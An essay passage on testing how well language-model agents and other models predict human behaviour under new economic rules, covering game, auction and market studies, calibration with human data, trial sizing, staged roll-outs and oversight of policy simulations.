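In *General Social Agents* (2026), Manning and Horton tried to make language models predict better by giving them instructions based on a theory of how people think. They began with a game in which two players each request an amount from 11 to 20. Both receive what they request, and a player who asks for one less than the other also gets a bonus. Someone who ignores the other player asks for 20. Someone who expects the other to ask for 20 asks for 19, someone who expects 19 asks for 18, and so on.

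Manning and Horton wrote prompts for GPT-4o agents that think different numbers of steps ahead. Then they searched for the mixture of agents whose requests best matched those made in an earlier experiment with fewer than 200 participants.

A close match with human behaviour in one game is weak evidence that a model will predict behaviour under other rules. Manning and Horton note that the instruction "you randomly offer between $6 and $9" might perfectly reproduce how people share $20, but makes no sense if there is only $5 to share. They therefore tested each mixture on held-out versions of the game. Prompts based on historical figures or personality types sometimes matched one version but failed on others. The mixture based on steps of reasoning predicted behaviour better than GPT-4o did without special instructions.

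The main test used games that almost certainly don't appear in any training data. Manning and Horton varied the possible requests, the bonus, how the money was split and other features, which gave 883,320 games. Some rewarded cooperation, and in others one player's gain was the other's loss. They drew 1,500 games at random and had 4,500 people play one each. They had finished the agents months earlier and registered the test in advance.

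In the average game, the tuned agents assigned 1.54 times as much probability as plain GPT-4o to the choices people made. A choice that plain GPT-4o gave a 10 per cent chance, for example, would get about 15 per cent from the tuned agents. The ratio was 1.38 against the Nash equilibrium, in which everyone plays their best reply to everyone else, and 1.48 against a standard economic model of people who think a limited number of steps ahead.

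This is the best evidence so far that a language model can predict how people behave under a rule for which no human data exist. The 1,500 games were a random sample, so the result also holds for the average of all 883,320 games, within a known margin of error.

Agents that predict behaviour well in the average game could still be badly wrong about the one rule that a designer's search selects. The test had about three players per game, too few to show which games the agents got badly wrong. It also covered only people's first attempt at each game, so it provides no evidence about what they do after they have learned to exploit a rule.

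### The same bidders in seven auctions

Shah, Zhu and colleagues tested rule changes more directly in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025, last revised September 2026). They had five language models bid in seven kinds of auction and compared the bids with results from published laboratory experiments.

In a first-price auction the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid, so it makes sense to bid less than the item is worth to you. In a second-price auction the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. Your bid then decides whether you win but not what you pay, so the best bid is what the item is worth to you. An ascending clock auction works much the same way, except that the price rises until only one bidder is left.

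The table gives the average distance between actual bids and the bids that theory recommends, as a percentage of the average recommended bid. In the last two columns, bidders' values for the item are related to each other. The human figures are approximate because they were reconstructed from published averages.

| Bidders | First-price | Second-price | Second-price, related values | Ascending clock, related values |
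|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 24.8 | 5.6 | 9.3 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 27.6 | 8.7 | 10.7 | 0.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24.1 | 9.7 | 9.6 | 5.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27.1 | 3.0 | 8.0 | too few bids |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.4 | no bids |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.2 | 54.9 | 53.1 | too few bids |

GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash mostly had difficulty with the same auctions as people did. Shah and colleagues could rank the errors on a common scale for five kinds of auction, and GPT-4o's ranking matched people's for eight of the ten possible pairs. They conclude that a designer can use such models to predict which of two auctions people will play worse, but not the size or direction of people's errors.

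When people make a mistake in a second-price auction, they nearly always bid too much, whereas 81 per cent of GPT-4o's mistakes were bids that were too low. Higher bids raise the price, so a seller who used GPT-4o to forecast revenue would tend to underestimate what the auction brings in. The mismatch is also some evidence that GPT-4o was not simply recalling what it had read, since economists have been writing about overbidding in these auctions for decades.

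GPT-5-mini, the only one of the five models that reasons at length before answering, bid almost exactly according to theory, so it was useless for predicting which auctions people find hard. All five models are now old. Newer ones reason better, so without special tuning they may resemble people even less. This is a problem for the argument that reasoning protects a simulation from the Lucas critique.

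Similarly, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, found that language models report their true preferences much more often than people do in comparable experiments with deferred acceptance, the procedure Boston uses to assign school places. A city that tested a procedure on language models could easily underestimate how many families would rank schools tactically instead of in their true order of preference.

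*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) treats a human choice as the rational answer plus a correction, and proposes that language models compute only the rational answer. If so, the models would be reliable stand-ins for people wherever the correction is small. This explanation fits GPT-5-mini well, but not GPT-4o or Llama-3-8B, which made large mistakes of their own.

The most worrying result comes from a public goods game. Punishment, which lets players pay to take money away from others, raises contributions in human groups. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports that it lowered them in four of the nine language models where the comparison was possible. First-round contributions were close to people's in eight of eleven models, but did not then fall over time as they do among people. A designer who checked only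 the first round would have trusted the simulation, and could then have rejected a rule that raises contributions among people.

### Five market rules and the same eight traders

A simulation can respond strongly to a rule without responding as people would. In *Artificial Institutions* (2026), Chupilkin set up a market with four buyers and four sellers, all played by language models. The item was worth 100, 90, 70 and 50 to the buyers, and cost the sellers 30, 45, 65 and 85. The group could gain at most 120, from three trades. Chupilkin changed only the trading rule and ran each version with GPT-5 mini, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

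| Trading rule | Share of the possible gain, all models | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call market: everyone submits a sealed offer and a computer matches them | 88.6% | 63.8% | 100% |
| Continuous double auction: traders arrive in turn and accept or post offers | 71.5% | 35.2% | 89.1% |
| Sellers post prices | 66.5% | 54.8% | 74.8% |
| Buyers post prices | 66.2% | 51.1% | 85.8% |
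| Bargaining in random pairs | 56.4% | 33.2% | 81.0% |

The rules also changed how buyers and sellers split the gains. Buyers took 84 per cent when sellers posted prices, but only 14 per cent when buyers posted them.

Part of the difference between the rules would appear even if traders never adapted. Suppose every trader states truthfully what the item is worth to them or what it costs them. The call market then matches the right people and achieves the full gain of 120. In random pairs, the buyer who values the item at 100 may meet the seller whose cost is 85, and together they gain only 15 while better matches are missed. Averaged over all possible pairings, honest traders would achieve 101 of the 120, or 84 per cent. A gap of 16 points between these two rules therefore comes from how they match traders, and is not evidence that anyone has reasoned about the rules.

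The actual gap was twice as large, so the language models' behaviour mattered too. But Chupilkin had no human traders to compare them with, and warns against reading the results as facts about human markets. Which rule worked better also depended on the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash did much better in random pairs than in the continuous double auction (81.0 per cent against 35.2), while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much worse (33.2 against 81.4). At least one of them must be a poor guide to which rule suits people better, and the simulation doesn't show which one.

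### Correcting a simulation with human data

Hullman and colleagues distinguish two ways to justify using simulated answers. Most researchers try to show that simulated and human answers are interchangeable. They compare the two in a few cases, find a good match and then rely on the simulation in similar cases where they have no human data. The alternative, statistical calibration, uses some human data from the same study to measure and remove the simulation's error.

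To show that a model's answers are interchangeable with people's, researchers must test it on cases it did not meet in training, since success on familiar cases is weak evidence of success on new ones. The model's remaining errors must also be unrelated to whatever the researchers want to study. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which a language model labelled 90 per cent of cases correctly, yet the effect estimated from those labels was off by about 30 per cent. Errors that depend on the rule can mislead a rule designer in the same way. If a model slightly underestimates contributions under the old rule and slightly overestimates them under the new one, it can be right on average and still badly exaggerate the benefit of switching.

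A small invented example shows how the correction works. A designer wants to know how much people would contribute, on average, under a new sharing rule. One hundred people play under it and give 5.0 coins on average. A language model, given a description of each of these people, predicts an average of 6.5. The designer also has descriptions of 10,000 others from the same population, for whom the model predicts 6.8. The corrected estimate is

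5.0 − λ × (6.5 − 6.8) = 5.0 + 0.3λ

With λ = 1, this gives 6.8 − 1.5 = 5.3, because the model overestimated the hundred players' giving by 1.5 coins. The estimate is higher than 5.0 because the predictions suggest that the hundred were a little less generous than the population they came from. With λ = 0, the designer ignores the simulation and keeps 5.0. The best λ depends on how well the model predicts which people give more. In large samples, the correction removes the model's bias however inaccurate the model is, as long as both groups come from the same population.

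The gain is usually small. If r is the correlation between people's contributions and the model's predictions for them, and simulated answers cost nothing, the best λ makes the human sample worth

1 / (1 − r²)

times its actual size. A correlation of 0.9 would make 100 people as informative as 526, but a correlation of 0.35 makes them as informative as only 114. Real studies have been close to the second figure. Hullman and colleagues describe one in which 100,000 simulated answers to moral dilemmas made 10,000 human answers worth at most 11,275, and another with a gain of up to 14 per cent. Van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, provide software for deciding how to split a budget between the two.

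A correction measured under the old rule may not work under the new one. Suppose the designer in the example had seen people play only under the old rule, where they gave 4.0 coins and the model predicted 4.5. Subtracting the same half coin from the model's prediction under the new rule would give 6.3, a full coin above the estimate based on people who had played under that rule. A trial of the new rule with a hundred people would have revealed the error, even without the 10,000 simulated answers.

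## What the cases share, and how to test a rule before adopting it

The nine cases relied on very different human models, and researchers tested some of them much harder than others.

| Case | Human model | New rule compared with old ones | How long people lived under it | Carry-over measured? | Did the prediction hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phillips curve | Fitted curve | Higher inflation, for longer | Years | No | No, though oil shocks confuse the picture |
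| Day-care fine; minimum wage | Assumption that norms stay fixed | A fine or wage floor where there had been none | 12 weeks; 15 periods | Yes | No |
| Boston schools | Logit model of preferences | Shorter menus of mostly familiar schools | One round of applications | No | Yes for preferences, no for who applied |
| Credit scoring | Invented formula for borrowers' responses | Whatever each retraining produced | Simulation only | No | Untested on people |
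| Kenyan phone app | Measured costs of changing habits | New mixtures of payments tried one at a time | Under a week per rule | No | Yes for robust rules; too pessimistic about standard ones |
| Democratic AI | Virtual players | Close to earlier versions in the training data | 10 rounds | No | Right winner in 14 of 15 comparisons, margins often wrong |
| Resource game | Virtual players | Mostly inside the range of the training rules | 40 rounds | No | Yes |
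| Tax schedules | Self-interested simulated workers | No human records to compare with | Five-minute games | No | Partly |
| Language models | Prompted or tuned language models | From small changes to entirely new games | Mostly a single decision | No | Mixed |

Most of the forecasts that held were for rules similar to ones people had already lived under. The forecasts failed for the Phillips curve and the day-care fine, which both put people in unfamiliar conditions. But the successful forecasts were also tested over short periods, from a few minutes to a single round of school applications, while those two failures took weeks or years to develop. Nine cases are too few to show whether unfamiliarity or time mattered more.

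The minimum-wage experiment shows that a forecast can also fail within one laboratory session. Researchers found the lasting effect because they removed the rule and kept watching. A "no" in the carry-over column means nobody measured carry-over, so it may well have occurred.

It is also hard to judge how far a new rule departs from past conditions. The Haifa fine was a small change in money terms, yet lateness doubled. Mexico's school subsidy had no precedent in the data used to forecast its effects, but the forecast was good because families already had to weigh school against wages.

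The tests below are listed roughly from cheapest to most expensive. The first two need no new participants if the records already cover several rules.

### Measuring the distance

The savings club's records covered bonuses from 0 to 20 per cent, so its 80 per cent bonus was 60 points above the top of that range. Anyone could have worked this out before any money was paid.

Most rules have more than one setting. Alsobay and colleagues described each public goods game by 14 settings, including the size of the group, the number of rounds, whether players could chat and what it cost to punish someone. Each game is a point in a 14-dimensional space, so a designer can measure how far a new game lies from the nearest one on record.

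Some settings matter much more than others, though. Alsobay and colleagues fitted a model that predicted how well groups would do when players could punish each other, then shuffled one setting at a time to see how much worse the predictions became. Shuffling whether players could chat raised the error by 60 per cent, while shuffling how much damage a punishment did for its cost made almost no difference. So when predicting how well such groups will do, whether two games match on chat matters more than whether their penalties are similar.

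The designer can run the new rule on virtual players and count how often it pays someone in a way that no player was paid in the training games. If the rule is a neural network, the designer would learn little from comparing its weights with those of older rules.

This test can't detect a difference that nobody recorded as a setting. For example, a designer who described the Haifa fine as "10 shekels" would have left out what parents learned about the owner from the notice.

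### Predicting rules kept out of the data

Alsobay and colleagues also ran an unusually thorough test on held-out rules. They compared games with and without punishment in 160 settings, spread evenly across the range of possible settings. They then drew 20 new settings at random and ran 8 to 12 games in each, with and without punishment. Their models had to use the new settings and the results without punishment to predict how efficient groups would be with it. A designer who knows how people behave now and is considering a new rule has the same task.

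The best model explained 53 per cent of the variation between the new settings. The average forecast of 53 academics explained 2 per cent, and that of 500 laypeople explained 5 per cent. None of the 553 people beat the model. But there were only twenty settings, and the margin of error on the model's lead over the academics just includes zero.

Good forecasts would be useful because the effect of punishment varied between settings. In the 20 new settings, the effect ranged from a 29 per cent improvement in a measure of group earnings to a 44 per cent reduction. A designer who tried punishment in one setting and then used it in another could have got either result.

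A harder version of the test holds out the rules closest to those a search would choose, instead of random ones. The designer runs the search once to find those rules, removes the most similar ones from the training data, refits the model and uses it to predict what people did under the removed rules. This takes only computing time. If the model fails, the designer has no reason to trust it on rules further in the same direction. Even if it passes, it may fail beyond the range of the records, as the savings club's line did.

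### Random rules and shifting preferences

When designers do collect new data, they have to choose between testing a few rules many times and testing many rules once each. Alsobay and colleagues ran each of their first 320 games under different conditions, because this gives the best estimates of how settings combine for a fixed number of participants. In their model, for example, longer games made punishment more effective only if players could chat. An experiment that varied one setting at a time could easily have missed this.

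The drawback of assigning rules at random is that some people have to live under bad ones. And if each group sees only one rule, the data can't show carry-over from one rule to the next.

Records from several rules may also help a designer forecast how a new one will change what people want. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tried this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) for recommenders, the programs that choose what to show people online. A recommender can increase engagement by finding things users like, or by moving users towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. The researchers trained a network on users' past choices under several recommenders, then used it to simulate how preferences would drift under one that nobody had yet deployed. They used a recommender that makes random suggestions as a rough stand-in for having no recommender.

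All the users were simulated, so the researchers could compare the forecasts with the users' true preferences. They trained one recommender purely to maximise engagement. The network estimated the recommender's engagement score at 6.49, close to the true figure of 6.40. The researchers also used a broader score, which counts how much users would have valued the same items with their original tastes and with the tastes they would have developed under random suggestions. The network estimated this score at 7.17, but the true figure was 3.36.

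The network badly underestimated how far this recommender had shifted people's preferences, but anyone who checked only the predicted engagement would have thought the network excellent. It still ranked the recommenders correctly. A recommender trained on the broader score actually did much better on that score, at 15.52.

Nobody can observe real users' true preferences. Carroll and colleagues' method infers them from choices, using an assumed formula for how people choose, so a forecast of this kind is better used to identify possible problems than to conclude that a rule is safe.

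### Longer trials

A trial can be large and well run and still end too soon. *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2013) studied a French programme in which private agencies helped graduates who had been out of work for at least six months. After eight months, graduates who had been offered help were more likely to have a stable job than those who hadn't. By 12 months, the difference had disappeared, so the programme had mainly helped people find work a little sooner.

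The designer should therefore fix the length of a trial in advance, based on the slowest response that seems likely, and not stop when the results look good. It also helps to check whether behaviour is still changing at the end, for instance by comparing the last quarter of the trial with the quarter before. In a laboratory, the same people can play several games in a row, as they did in the resource game.

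A flat line at the end is reassuring but proves little about behaviour that takes years, such as choosing a career or where to live.

### Paying people to beat the rule

Most people in a trial want to finish it and collect their money. Once a rule is in force, a few people will also study it for months. To find out sooner what they might discover, a designer can publish the rule, provide a calculator for trying it out, let people talk to each other and offer a prize to whoever gains most without doing what the rule is supposed to encourage. Software companies pay outsiders to report security flaws for much the same reason. In Kenya, disclosing the standard formula made it less accurate even without a prize.

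If the rule is a neural network, people would need a simulator that shows what they would receive for any choice they enter.

This test finds loopholes but doesn't measure how many people will use them. Players offered a prize for cheating also learn that cheating is acceptable, which could change the norms the designer is trying to measure. These players should be in separate groups, and their choices shouldn't be treated as ordinary behaviour in the human model. The test will also miss schemes that need a whole city to take part.

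### Taking the rule away

To measure carry-over, a designer can copy the Haifa study and withdraw the new rule from some groups while others keep the old one throughout. Without the comparison groups, the designer might mistake practice or boredom for a lasting effect of the rule.

In most of the laboratory games, this would have added only a few minutes. It would be much harder with a tax or a school system, where people may have made irreversible decisions under the new rule.

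Withdrawing a rule can also change what people believe, as when a day-care centre cancels a fine for lateness and parents conclude that the owner no longer cares about punctuality. If an effect outlasts the rule, people who join later can help to explain it, as new families could have in Haifa. If these newcomers soon behave like everyone else, the effect has become part of the group's habits; otherwise, it probably depends on what the others learned while the rule was in force.

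### How many groups a trial needs

Any test with people can fail because it is too small. Suppose a designer wants to know whether a new sharing rule changes contributions by 5 percentage points. An effect of that size is realistic, since Alsobay and colleagues found that punishment raised average contributions from 73 to 80 per cent of what players had.

Say that group averages, each of which counts as one observation, have a standard deviation of 20 points, and that the designer wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change, with a test that gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time. The number of groups needed under each rule is

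2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² / 5² ≈ 251

The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance of success. With four players in a group, this makes about 1,000 people under each rule and 2,000 in all.

| Groups under each rule | People in total | Chance of detecting a 5-point change |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 160 | 12% |
| 40 | 320 | 20% |
| 80 | 640 | 35% |
| 251 | 2,008 | 80% |

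A pilot with 20 groups under each rule would miss the change about seven times out of eight, so a finding of "no significant effect" would give the designer almost no information. The pilot would also exaggerate any change it did detect, because with so few groups a difference has to exceed 12 points to be statistically significant.

Detecting carry-over usually requires an even larger trial. If half of the 5 points remain after the rule ends, as half of the wage rise did in Zurich, the designer needs four times as many groups, or about 1,000 under each rule. This may be one reason so few researchers have looked for carry-over.

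Observing each group before the change reduces the number of groups needed. If a group's contributions before and after have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the earlier figures lowers that number from 251 to 128.

### A roll-out in stages

Eventually someone has to try the rule on the people it is meant for. A government that introduces a rule everywhere at once can compare the results only with the past, which is often misleading. Campbell (1969), in *Reforms as Experiments*, describes how Connecticut began punishing speeding much more severely after a record number of road deaths in 1955. The next year deaths fell from 324 to 284, and the governor announced that the policy had saved 40 lives. But deaths usually fall after a record year anyway, and they also fell in neighbouring states. Campbell concludes that the policy probably had some effect, mainly because Connecticut's death rate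 kept falling faster than its neighbours' over the following years.

A staged roll-out provides a better comparison if the places that go first are chosen at random. Campbell suggests letting the usual political bargaining settle which areas are eligible, then using a public lottery to choose between matched pairs. Governments can rarely introduce a reform everywhere on the same day, so choosing the order at random may have few drawbacks.

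Campbell also advises governments not to change how they keep records while they are changing a policy. After Orlando Wilson reorganised the Chicago police, recorded petty thefts rose sharply because he had also changed how officers kept records. Boston's forecasters had a similar problem when they misread how the city recorded children moving up a grade.

People who are still under the old rule may not be a fair comparison, because the new rule can affect them too. Crépon and colleagues tested this by randomly choosing what share of eligible graduates to offer help in each of 235 local job markets, from none to all. Participants found 57 more long-term jobs per 1,000 people than other graduates in areas that had the programme, but only 36 more than graduates in areas without it. The difference of 21 reflects jobs that the non-participants in programme areas would have found if there had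 been no programme.

For every 1,000 participants, there were about 2,300 such graduates in the same areas, and an estimated 48 of them missed out on a job. By these estimates, the programme destroyed more jobs than it created, but Crépon and colleagues warn against taking this literally because zero net effect is well within the margin of error. The losses also didn't clearly grow with the share of graduates who were offered help. But an ordinary trial, which randomises people within each area, would have shown 57 new jobs and no losses.

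A credit score could have the same problem. If a bank has a fixed sum to lend, borrowers who learn to raise their scores will get loans that would otherwise have gone to borrowers who haven't. A trial in which only a few customers know the formula would therefore make publishing it look better for customers than it is. The remedy is to vary the share of people under the new rule from place to place, and keep some places entirely under the old one.

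Before each stage, the designer should publish a forecast range and the limits at which the roll-out will stop. For a sharing rule, the forecast might be that people will contribute between 55 and 65 per cent, and the roll-out might stop if contributions fall below 45 per cent or the poorest players lose a tenth of their earnings. If nobody writes these down first, it is easy to call almost any result a success. The limits should be loose enough to allow for chance variation, because repeated checks produce false alarms. Five independent checks, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, would stop a harmless rule 23 per cent of the time.

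Campbell thought politics was a large part of the difficulty. Officials who have promised that a reform will work have a political reason to avoid learning that it hasn't. He suggested that they instead commit to solving the problem and name the alternative in advance. For example, they could say they will try Policy A for five years and switch to Policy B if there has been no significant improvement.

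### Who checks the simulation

A stopping limit is of little use if the people who want the rule also decide whether the limit has been reached. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) applies a similar principle to governments that use simulations built on language models. It argues that whoever commissions a simulation should not control its validation. The official record should show who chose the scenarios and what the model can't capture, and the people affected should have a formal way to contest the simulation's use. The paper also calls for developers to publish a report on how they validated each simulation, and to keep updating the report with the simulation's later successes and failures.

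Their other conditions concern the people being simulated. Governments should not treat predictions about marginalised groups as neutral technical findings, partly because the historical records used to check those predictions may reflect discrimination. They should also involve people in designing any simulation of them, including choosing the scenarios and what to measure. This can also help catch errors, because people can often tell when a model's assumptions about them are wrong. For example, drivers could point out the side streets that avoid a congestion charge. They would find it harder to say what they will do once everyone else is using those streets, so consultation can't replace a trial.

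Luo and colleagues argue that the usual measures of accuracy don't work for such simulations, because nobody sees what would have happened under the policies a government rejects. They are right about the rejected policies, but a staged roll-out shows whether the forecast for the adopted policy was correct.

An accurate simulation can also do harm. A government with a good model of how immigrants respond to policy could use it to improve their access to health care, or to work out how to deport as many of them as possible. None of the tests above would distinguish between these uses.

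### The objection that a trial always ends

People in a trial know, or suspect, that the rule won't last, so a trial can understate the effect of a permanent rule. Few parents would move house for a school menu that might be gone in a year. A trial can also exaggerate the effect. With a temporary investment tax credit, to take Lucas's example, firms would hurry to use it before it ended. Campbell lists the artificiality of experimental conditions among the standard reasons a result may not apply elsewhere. If a trial has stopping limits, people who dislike the rule may also behave badly on purpose to get it withdrawn.

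A successful trial doesn't prove that a permanent rule will succeed, as the objection says. But the trial can still test the model of human behaviour if the designer forecasts how people will act under the trial's own conditions, where the rule is temporary and covers only some people, and then compares that forecast with what they do. If the model can't predict six months of behaviour under a temporary rule, there is little reason to trust its prediction for twenty years under a permanent one.

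A designer can also measure how much a rule's expected length matters by promising to keep the rule for one year in some towns and ten years in others. If people in both groups behave alike in the first year, a short trial is probably a reasonable guide to the early effects of a permanent rule. If they don't, the difference at least shows whether a short trial overstates or understates those effects.

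Some changes happen too slowly for any of these tests to detect, such as changes in what children who grow up under a rule consider fair. A government can detect those only if it keeps measuring after it adopts the rule, and it will have nothing to compare the results with unless it leaves a few towns under the old rule.
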